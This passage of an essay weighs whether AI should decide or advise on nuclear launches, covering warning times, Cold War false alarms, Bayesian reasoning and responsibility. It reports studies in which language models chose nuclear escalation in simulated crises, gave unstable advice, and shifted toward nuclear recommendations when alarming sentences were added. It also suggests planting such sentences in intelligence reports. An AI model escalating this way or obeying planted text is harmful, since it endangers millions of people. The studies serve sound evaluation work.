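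AI could shorten only some of these steps. Satellites already detect the launch after about a minute, so instant analysis would save at most the next three minutes. Most of the following five minutes are spent reaching people, and Blair notes that in exercises and real incidents, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time. Ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, and software cannot speed this up because the missiles must first come within the radars' view.

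The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied this problem after Congress asked for a study. Its team interviewed 33 experts and ran two table-top exercises. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) conclude that even perfect detection would gain only "additional seconds or minutes" in a large-scale attack. They see more value in extra warning when the enemy targets the President, who might then have time to escape.

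### Missiles from submarines

The argument for autonomy is most persuasive for a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the last American missile leaves its silo ten minutes after the President decides to launch. If the steps in that timeline take as long in a submarine attack, the President must decide by minute 5, but his briefing doesn't end until minute 10.

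An autonomous system could meet the deadline. If it recognised the attack at minute 1, and it then took nine minutes to send the order, for the crews to carry it out and for the missiles to leave their silos, the last missile would leave at minute 10. A faster procedure that left the decision with the President would give him very little time. If software assessed the launch in 30 seconds and an aide reached him within one more minute, he would have two and a half minutes before the deadline, with no briefing or conference.

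The machine would have no more evidence than an officer, though. It could compare satellite readings faster, but it would still have to order the launch long before anyone could see whether warheads were arriving. Its speed would also not help against the offshore attack that Blair describes, in which stealthy Russian submarines launch stealthy cruise missiles. He thinks American sensors would probably miss these missiles throughout their flight, in which case the machine would have no warning to analyze.

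### Hypersonic weapons and the three-minute window

A hypersonic glide weapon rises on a rocket, then glides and steers through the upper atmosphere. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) claims that such weapons cut the traditional decision window from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to under 10. The traditional figure appears to be the flight time, though, and Blair and Lewis already put the time left for a decision at under 10 minutes. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando writes in the journal Survival that hypersonic weapons and radar evasion reduce the window to as little as three minutes.

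The speed of gliders cannot explain these figures for attacks between continents. *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2020) reports computer simulations in which gliders cover such distances more slowly than comparable ballistic missiles on flatter, lower paths than usual. An attacker who only wanted to arrive sooner could therefore use a ballistic missile. AI Frontiers also accepts that gliders are not much faster, and attributes the shorter warning to later detection.

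Later detection is a real problem for radar. Because the Earth is curved, a radar on the ground can see an object at height $h$ only within a distance of about

$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh},$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A ballistic missile 1,000 km up comes into view about 3,600 km away, or nine or ten minutes before it reaches the radar. A glider 50 km up comes into view about 800 km away. At 20 times the speed of sound, or roughly 6 km per second, it arrives a little over two minutes later. A state whose only warning came from a radar beside the target would therefore have about as little time as Orlando suggests.

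The United States has more than that. Its satellites can detect the glider's rocket as they do any other large missile launch, and the glider's surface then becomes hot enough to give off strong infrared radiation. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders remain visible to sensors, but Chambers and colleagues say that existing radars and satellites are not well placed to detect and characterise weapons that manoeuvre at high speed. These findings are compatible if satellites can detect the launch and the hot glider but the warning system cannot yet track the glider well or predict its target. O'Brien adds that the President would probably know how many weapons were coming and could use the extra flight time to leave Washington.

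The larger difficulty is confirmation, because American warning staff want radar to back up what the satellites report. Suppose a glider takes five minutes longer than a ballistic missile and flies past the American radar in Greenland towards the silos in North Dakota, about 3,400 km further on. The radar would first see it about 12 minutes before impact. With the other steps as in Blair's timeline, the time left for a decision would be roughly as follows (all times are minutes after launch, except in the last column):

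| Attack | First warheads arrive | President can start deliberating | Latest decision | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missile | 27 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Submarine-launched missile | 15 | 10 | 5 | none |
| Glider, acting on satellites alone | 32 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Glider, waiting for radar | 32 | 20 | 22 | 2 |

If the glider flew around the Greenland radar, the President could not wait for radar at all. Single-digit figures are therefore plausible for an intercontinental glider only if he insists on radar confirmation before deciding. He is under pressure to trust one kind of sensor, and a machine that launched within the same deadline would also have to rely on it. More satellites would improve tracking, but they would not replace a sensor that works on a different principle.

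Other very short warning times are for weapons launched close to their targets. Klare mentions hypersonic missiles with flight times as short as five minutes, enough to cover about 500 km at five times the speed of sound. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile may leave six minutes between launch and impact. Wright (2025), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, explains that this weapon, unlike a glider, has an engine that powers it for much of its flight. At five times the speed of sound it would travel about 550 km in six minutes, so the launcher would have to be near the American coast. A missile flying at that speed from Moscow would take nearly an hour and a half to reach Washington, if it had the range.

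Lowther and McGiffin later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision". If they mean the six-minute flight time again, they have confused it with decision time, because a flight that short leaves no time to decide. If they mean an ordinary missile attack, six minutes is close to Blair's figure, but new technology does little to explain it.

### Does the response have to come before the impact?

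The time budget assumes that the state wants to fire its land-based missiles before it loses them. A state with a secure second-strike capability does not have to. Much of the American response is planned to come after Russian warheads have exploded. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after it.

Chambers and colleagues report that several US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, although the country keeps the option. If an enemy attacked only some of the silos, the submarines and hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, so the President would have little reason to hurry. They consider a massive attack on American nuclear forces the least likely of the extreme situations they studied.

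A simple calculation shows why submarines matter so much. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is true, $L$ the extra harm from waiting if it is true, and $W$ the harm from launching if it is false. Launching is the better choice only if $pL > (1-p)W$, which means

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

Firing back does not stop warheads already in flight, so the harm from waiting is mainly the lost weapons and the damage they could have prevented, rather than the harm from the attack itself. If the harm from waiting is a thousandth of the harm from a war started by mistake, the leader should be more than 99.9% sure the attack is real before launching. If it is a tenth, 91% is enough. If the two harms are equal, because the state would otherwise lose its whole arsenal and perhaps its independence, she should launch if the attack is more likely to be real than not.

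Supporters of prompt launch can reply that its value lies in deterring war. The physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. Chambers and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker will be less tempted to strike if it cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. But this requires only that the attacker think a prompt launch is possible, and the United States can already launch promptly without a machine that is certain to do so.

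A better reply is that an attack could kill leaders or cut their communications. Submarines are useless for retaliation if nobody with authority can reach them. A president who expects to die within minutes, or to lose contact with his forces, may feel he has to order a launch at once. Chambers and colleagues recommend stronger communications for this reason. American law already provides a line of succession, and O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, sealed instructions for submarine captains and mid-air refuelling for the President's aircraft. These measures reduce the danger without letting a machine decide whether to launch, although no state can be certain that they would all work in a nuclear war.

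The reply that a state can afford to wait is much weaker for states with few or vulnerable weapons. Orlando notes that neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less time than Cold War rivals did. Islamabad and New Delhi are roughly 700 km apart. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile that takes off at 45 degrees and travels a distance $d$ stays in the air for

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{g}},$$

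where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 700 km, this gives about six minutes. The steps in Blair's timeline other than the President's deliberation take about 20 minutes, so even a procedure three times as fast would leave no time to decide.

This is probably the strongest version of the argument from time, because even better briefings and a faster conference would not let people approve a response before impact. But the short flight also makes an autonomous response more dangerous. The machine would have to act on a few minutes of readings, possibly from one kind of sensor, and a mistaken response would reach the other country before either government could explain it. That country's government would have just as little time and might also have an autonomous system.

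Launching before impact is therefore extremely risky for India and Pakistan, whether a person or a machine gives the order. Spreading out and hiding mobile launchers during a crisis would give them more reason to wait, though the movement might itself alarm the other side. A state that could neither hide its weapons nor wait would have a real reason to want autonomy, though its neighbours could reasonably fear the result.

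### Changing the deadline

A state can change the deadline, since it comes largely from the state's own choices about its forces. If the United States gave up launch on warning, the President would no longer have to decide by minute 17. He could wait to see whether anything exploded, find out where, and consult people who had missed the first call. That would give him hours or even days more, compared with a few minutes from perfect warning software.

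The idea of giving up quick launch has attracted people of very different politics. Fred Iklé, who later became an official in the Reagan administration, denounced launch on warning in the Washington Post. George W. Bush called the capability for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", as the National Security Archive records. Some strategists would go further and scrap the land-based missiles, which are the main reason for launching quickly. Yet decades after the Cold War, America's silo-based Minuteman missiles are still on high alert.

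Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up prompt launch. They think giving it up would reduce the risk of a hurried mistake, but would also deprive the President of an option he might need in an extreme case and show adversaries and allies that he lacked it. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes a long dispute over "de-alerting", which means making weapons slower to fire. Critics allege that the United States and Russia rely on launch on warning in practice, whatever their official policies, while defenders answer that readiness deters attack. De-alerting can also create a new race, since a state that returns its weapons to readiness in a crisis may look as if it is preparing to strike.

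These are reasons to change posture carefully, but they give little support to autonomy. A state that considers prompt launch essential to deterrence can keep it under human control, as the United States does. If that became impossible, the state would have to compare the autonomous system with mobile missiles, more submarines at sea and stronger communications, as well as with its present procedure. Lowther and McGiffin consider mobile missiles, and their main objection is to the lives that would be lost in absorbing a first strike. But if a first strike is already on its way, their automated response would not save those lives unless it destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet launched.

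Their idea of stationing missiles closer to rivals would make the time problem worse. It might push a rival into arms control, as they hope, but it might also persuade the rival to adopt launch on warning or an automated response. The United States would then depend on that system not making a mistake.

### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

A more modest proposal keeps the decision with people and uses AI to give them more time. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that this would work, because people would have to spend the extra time checking the software's output. They argue that checking is necessary because a system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular warning, may make strange errors that a person would easily avoid, and often cannot give reasons that people understand.

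Even very accurate software would need checking, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it classifies 1,000 launches and other hot events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, while a real attack happens once in a thousand years. It will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. Even if it never misses a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

In a week of severe crisis with a 1% chance of attack, the same software classifies about 20 events and has a 0.2% chance of raising a false alarm. An alarm is now about 83% likely to be true, mostly because of the political situation. Someone has to take that situation into account when judging the alarm. Even then, 83% is well below the 91% that a state with moderately vulnerable forces would need in the earlier calculation.

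Suppose AI reduces the initial assessment in Blair's timeline from three minutes to 30 seconds. If nobody checks the result, the President has nine and a half minutes to deliberate instead of seven. If officers spend one minute checking it before they call him, he has eight and a half. If they spend four minutes, he has five and a half, which is less time than he would have without AI.

This assumes that the officers check the alarm before they call the President. They could start both at once, since reaching him and his advisers takes about five minutes. If the AI raises the alarm at minute 1.5, a four-minute check ends at minute 5.5, before the conference is ready, and the President keeps all two and a half minutes saved. The saving disappears only if the check needs evidence that is not yet available, such as radar, or if he uses his own time to ask why the software is so confident. Amoroso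 and colleagues claim only that checking may cancel the gain, which is correct.

If the officers called the President before finishing the check, he would hear about more false alarms, and might learn either to ignore them or to start deciding before the officers had an answer. The state would have to give the officers clear authority to cancel the alarm, and it would have to make sure that an unfinished check never counted as a confirmation.

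### Warning that comes earlier

AI may be able to gain far more time before any missile is launched. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of preparations for an attack, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice departures from it, but this skill has since declined. Such warnings could come hours or days before a launch, giving advisers time to meet and think through their options.

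O'Brien opposes automated launch but thinks AI would be invaluable for this work. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect these observations until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. The problem has grown with the number of sensors. O'Brien reports that in 2014 the US Navy used as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected.

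Clearer warning could also help after a suspected launch. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the launch's heat with records of known missiles, and look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. If this worked, officers could dismiss some false alarms before they reached the President, which would help more by sparing him decisions than by saving time.

None of these uses requires a machine to act without approval. But earlier warning tends to be less certain, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the government might read too much into an adversary's movements. They think this risk is manageable because the warning would prompt planning instead of a launch. That may be too optimistic if the planning includes sending submarines to sea or preparing bombers, which the other side could notice and misread. A strategy of striking first would also need early warning, and Lowther and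 McGiffin list such a strategy among their alternatives. The extra hours reduce the danger only if leaders use them to check whether the threat is real and to make their own forces harder to destroy.

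## Human and machine judgement compared, and the argument from responsibility

Extra minutes help only if the people who get them judge better than a machine would. The usual evidence that they do comes from the false alarms of the Cold War, when machines signalled incoming missiles and people did not believe the warnings.

### Alarms that people did not believe

In early October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as a large missile attack. The radar's pulses took about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and the computer treated the echoes as objects much closer to Earth because its designers had not expected echoes from so far away. Later retellings put the system's confidence in its attack warning at 99.9%, but that figure should be treated with some caution. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian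 command that watches for attacks, knew that the radar had only just entered service. They also knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting and might have been killed in an attack. Accounts differ about how much his visit mattered compared with the lack of any other sign of war.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the government's emergency command plane took off. UPI (2019) says the computers had mistaken a drill for a real attack, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The scare is usually said to have lasted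 about six minutes.

The most famous story about this alarm may belong to a different alarm or to none. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, in which an aide, William Odom, wakes President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. The Archive once dated this call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980 and puts the number of missiles at 2,200. According to Odom's own notes, which the Archive has since published, he listened in on the warning conference in June. The notes leave some doubt about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it. He may have merged two alarms, though the alarms themselves are well documented.

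The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* reports that the screens that night showed 2 missiles, then 0, then 200. This made the operators suspicious, since a real attack was unlikely to disappear and return a hundred times larger. The usual explanation is that NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip turned some zeros into twos.

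Another false warning came three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo to Brzezinski, calls the second set of data "almost identical" to the first. This time the staff handled the warning without calling a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews started their engines.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably set off the satellite's sensors.

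The political situation was a reason to doubt the 1960 alarm but to believe the one in 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before Petrov's alarm. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990 that concluded the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger" in 1983.

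Much of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he also said he had been far from sure. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from radar, so it is unclear whether he prevented a war.

### What the false alarms can prove

People caused some of these alarms. In 1979 someone let test data reach live screens, and the engineers of the Greenland radar had failed to account for the moon. Machines also helped correct some of the errors. The officers in 1979 dismissed the apparent attack because the satellites and radars showed no sign of it. A simple program that compared the screens with the original sensor data could have detected the false alarm faster.

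Khrushchev's visit and Petrov's remark about the five missiles are better evidence for human judgement, because nobody had programmed the warning systems to consider either. Engineers can add such a rule after a false alarm, as they did for the moon. But people had to judge the first moonrise alarm without that rule, and the next strange error will probably also be one that no programmer has anticipated.

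We also see only the cases that ended well. If an officer had believed one of these alarms and a nuclear war had followed, there might have been no survivors to record it. Even without this problem, five alarms are very few. If the chance of wrongly accepting such an alarm is $q$, the chance of rejecting all five is $(1-q)^5$. This is still 5% when $q$ is 45%, so five successes out of five can't rule out (at the usual 95% level) that people would fail nearly half the time. Accepting a false alarm would not necessarily have led to a launch, since someone higher up might still have stopped it.

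Petrov, who had trained as an engineer, thought some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. If he was right, the Soviet warning system depended partly on who was on duty that night.

Finally, the officers had time to check. The three-minute decision window that Orlando warns of is about half the time it took to resolve the November 1979 alarm. The Cold War cases therefore show that people can catch an unfamiliar error when they have a few minutes and a second source of information, but not that they do so reliably or could do it in three minutes.

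### Why the same alarm can be almost certainly false or probably true

Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms on an ordinary day are false, even from a very accurate warning system. Suppose the probability of an attack on such a day is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. In a million such days there would be about one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

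In general, if $p$ is the probability of an attack that day, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 9% |
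| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Severe crisis, better system | 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Even after a hundredfold cut in false alarms, an alarm on an ordinary day is still wrong about ten times out of eleven. In the crisis, an alarm from the original system is right about ten times out of eleven. The political context therefore affects how likely an alarm is to be real more than the quality of the sensor does.

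Nobody knows the chance of an attack during a crisis, and two sensible advisers could easily disagree by a factor of ten. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the 91% would fall to 50%. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces around and put tired crews on alert. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1%, that alone would lower the 91% to 50%.

The details of the alarm matter as well. In the crisis case with the original system, the odds are 10 to 1 that the attack is real. Suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. A five-missile alarm is then 50 times more typical of an error, which cuts the odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%. If radar would have seen 95% of real attacks by now and has seen nothing, the odds fall by another factor of about 20 and the probability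 is only 1%. Petrov could not have known such numbers, and mine are not measurements of anything, but this is roughly how his reasons could outweigh a very tense political situation. (The calculation also assumes that the radar's silence and the small number of missiles are independent pieces of evidence.)

A computer can do this arithmetic more reliably than a frightened officer, but supplying the numbers and noticing which facts matter is harder. A conventional program considers only the inputs its designers listed, and they would probably not have listed the Soviet leader's travel plans. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues more broadly that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic environment, or even help them much with it, and that greater dependence on AI makes human involvement more important.

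Large language models weaken the objection, since they can read news reports, diplomatic cables and old studies of Soviet doctrine without needing a fixed list of inputs. Such a model could easily have connected Khrushchev's visit with the alarm. The main question now is whether these models judge crises sensibly and consistently, which several research groups have tried to test since 2024.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

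The most widely reported test comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

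Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was evidently GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Retellings have confused this result with another in the paper, that both sides signalled in 95% of games. At least one side signalled in every game. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling.

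Payne gave each action a hidden score and counted any action scored 450 (a tactical nuclear strike on a military target) or higher as nuclear use. This included threats against cities, scored 850, and preparations for a strategic strike, scored 950. A player who went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. This probably doesn't change the result much, since Payne reports only three cases in which players made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

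The percentage is also a share of whole games, each with about 31 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. These make up about 4% of all choices, and the share would rise to about 11% if every player's final move was also that high. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices would do so at least once in nearly half of games this long.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three cases. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

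The rules help explain this, because they gave a player who wanted to win good reasons to escalate. The player who took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The published rules count military losses but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, players were also told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. This would be worrying in a system meant to help when decision time is short. But the games with deadlines also had different and often more threatening scenarios, and Payne accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

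A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios with real countries in the leader's role. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had to recommend one of five responses. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Payne's category includes threats against cities as well as actual use, so the gap between 95% and 2% overstates the conflict between the two studies.

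The answers were unstable, however. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Engineers could make a model's answers more consistent, but that would not make them right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

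The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. When advising China, for example, models often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish good use of context from prejudice.

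The third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), produced the most extreme numbers. It put nine models in the final round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching won the game immediately, and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and stated that the model's leaders expected it to win. The launch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, scenario and language.

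When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning comfortably, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. There is no obvious reason why a government's military options should depend on the language a model reasons in.

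GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation in the benchmark, reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 64% of its games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language Touchent tested. So an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons means little without details of the game.

None of these studies had a human comparison group, so they cannot show whether people would have done better. The closest comparison is an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). It had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a US-China crisis near Taiwan, and then had three older GPT models simulate such teams. Jensen and colleagues point out that this game had no nuclear options.

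The models behaved like the experts in many respects. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9. But the models could be more aggressive, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions also had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", so they lacked the disagreement between advisers that may be part of the value of human judgement.

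### What a game without real stakes can show

Rates of nuclear use in wargames are poor predictions of what people or machines would do in a real crisis. A person who destroys an opponent's cities in a board game isn't necessarily dangerous in real life, and the same may be true of a language model. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game, partly because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Human experts in a wargame also know that nobody will die.

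Panda and Reddie (2026) make a related criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study how people decide, so a game played only by language models provides evidence about the models but very little about human conflict. This is right, but researchers can still use the games to study the models, which is what matters if armed forces want to use the models.

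The most useful results for that purpose are the comparisons within a study. If a model's recommendation changes when researchers ask again or change the language of the reasoning, the model is unreliable for reasons unrelated to the missing stakes. A good result would prove less, because a model that never launched in a simulation might still fail in a real crisis that looked different.

The games also offer some evidence on how well models judge an opponent. Payne had each player forecast the other's next move. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the actual move, on a scale that reaches 1,000, in 66% of cases, against 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. That seems fairly good, but 6% to 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In two games, Gemini's reasoning referred to GPT-5.2's habit of making threats without acting on them, just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. People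 also underestimate their opponents, which is especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

### Few examples, and an enemy who lies

Developers have no real nuclear attacks to train a warning model on, and the serious false alarms that are publicly known are too few. A simulation contains only the errors that its developers have imagined. In 1960, early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, and a simulation written the year before would probably have left that error out.

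Language models have plenty of text about nuclear strategy to learn from, but Panda and Reddie suspect that this text is one reason the models escalate. The classic books are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, so that their threats will deter, and tend to discuss doubts in private. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, developers could improve the models by adding more material about restraint, but there would still be no examples of leaders doing the right thing under nuclear attack.

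People lack this experience too, and officers also train on simulations. But people can draw on other experience when a situation is unfamiliar. They know, for example, that new equipment breaks and that leaders are unlikely to order an attack on a city they are visiting. Language models have absorbed some of this knowledge from text, so the human advantage is probably smaller than it was in 1983, though nobody has measured it.

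Deliberate deception is a different problem, because an enemy looks for errors that chance would rarely produce. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a machine-learning system misclassify it. An enemy might alter sensor data in a similar way, or tamper with training data. In the benchmark, adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the language model DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points. An enemy who could plant a few such sentences in intelligence reports might shift a model's advice in the same way.

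Human beings are also easy to deceive. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt held so many military exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli intelligence dismissed the preparations for the real attack as another one. But an enemy who steals a copy of a warning program can try thousands of tricks on it in private until one works, and that trick will probably work on every other copy. The enemy cannot rehearse this way on a particular officer. Human judgement has less of an advantage here if all the officers have the same training and look at the same AI-generated summary.

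The evidence supports keeping people involved in judging warnings for now, mostly because they can use a separate source of information and notice things that nobody programmed a machine to detect. But if machines judged warnings better than people in realistic trials, an argument based only on performance would favour the machines.

### Someone who can answer for it

Many people who, like Shanahan, want to reserve nuclear launches for human leaders would probably hold that view even if a machine made fewer mistakes. The view also does not depend on fears of an AI that escapes human control. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) sets those fears aside and considers the "more mundane" possibility that a country could go to war without anyone having really decided to, even if the machine obeyed perfectly.

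The argument can be put like this:

1. Using nuclear weapons means killing people, possibly millions of them.
2. Killing on that scale is permissible only if someone who can answer for it has decided on it.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything.
4. If a machine launches without a person's approval, nobody who can answer for that launch has decided on it.
5. So a person must decide.

To answer for a decision, in this sense, is to have had reasons for it, to have been able to decide otherwise, and to be someone whom others can rightly blame or punish. A computer can print reasons. In one of the Japanese answers in Touchent's study, the model wrote that there was no reason to pay the "moral cost" of a launch. But the model would not have paid that cost, because nobody could punish it in a way that mattered and it would not have to live with what it had done. Some philosophers think that a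 future AI might be a moral agent, in which case the third premise would need reconsidering, but no government claims this about its warning software.

Critics are more likely to attack the fourth premise. They can argue that the leader who switched the machine on can answer for what it does, as a man who leaves a spring gun in his house answers for the burglar it kills. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered this reply for autonomous weapons in 2007 and argued that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander or the programmer responsible for each choice. He also argued that the machine cannot be held responsible in their place.

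Sparrow's argument seems too generous to the leader. She knew that the machine might launch by mistake, so we can blame her for taking that risk. But she is answering for a decision she made months earlier about a type of situation. She never judged whether this attack was real, or whether these particular people should die for it. The fourth premise is plausible only if the second requires a judgement about the particular case, and someone who thinks a carefully considered policy is enough will reject the argument here.

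Another difficulty is that it may be impossible for anyone to answer for a nuclear war. There might be no court, parliament or voters left, and the leader might be dead. One response is that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the decision. That may be true, but it turns the argument back into one about performance, which a better machine could defeat. To avoid this, defenders of the argument have to say that the victims are owed a decision by someone who can understand what their deaths mean, whether or not anyone is ever held to account. A great many people find this claim convincing, but I don't know how to prove it to someone who doesn't.

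The argument also requires more than a signature, since a leader who approves an AI-written recommendation she doesn't understand can say little when asked for her reasons. But it doesn't ensure that her decision is good. A leader who understands everything and launches out of anger satisfies every premise except perhaps the second, which gives only a necessary condition.

### Does the argument forbid a safer machine?

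Suppose a wrongful launch would kill 10 million people, and the chance of one each year is 10 in a million with a human procedure and 1 in a million with an autonomous machine. The expected number of deaths is then 100 a year with the human procedure and 10 with the machine. Someone who insists on the human procedure because a person must be able to answer for the decision accepts 90 more expected deaths a year. The people at risk might reasonably prefer the machine.

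A strict supporter of the argument can accept this consequence, just as some people refuse to kill one innocent person to save five. A more moderate supporter can say that having someone answer for the decision is worth some additional risk, but not unlimited risk. The argument then raises the burden of proof for an autonomous launch system instead of forbidding it. Both supporters can add that nobody has shown any such machine to be safer, and that the record of false alarms and simulations is far too thin to show it. This is a good practical reply today, but it does not answer the moral question.

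A better answer is to require both, so that a person decides whether to launch and the machine can block any launch it judges wrongful. The second premise is about who decides to kill, so it does not forbid a machine that can only block launches. A wrongful launch would then require both the person and the machine to make a mistake. If the machine's judgement stays as good as before, the chance of a wrongful launch cannot exceed the autonomous machine's 1 in a million, even if the person approves everything, and it will be lower if she catches any of the machine's errors.

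This arrangement has the usual disadvantages of a veto, since the machine may block a valid order or an enemy may learn to trigger a block. It also depends on designers staying careful even though they expect a person to catch errors. An autonomous machine has the advantage only if a state fears its leaders will be dead, cut off or unwilling to act when it wants to retaliate.

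## The argument that automatic retaliation deters better

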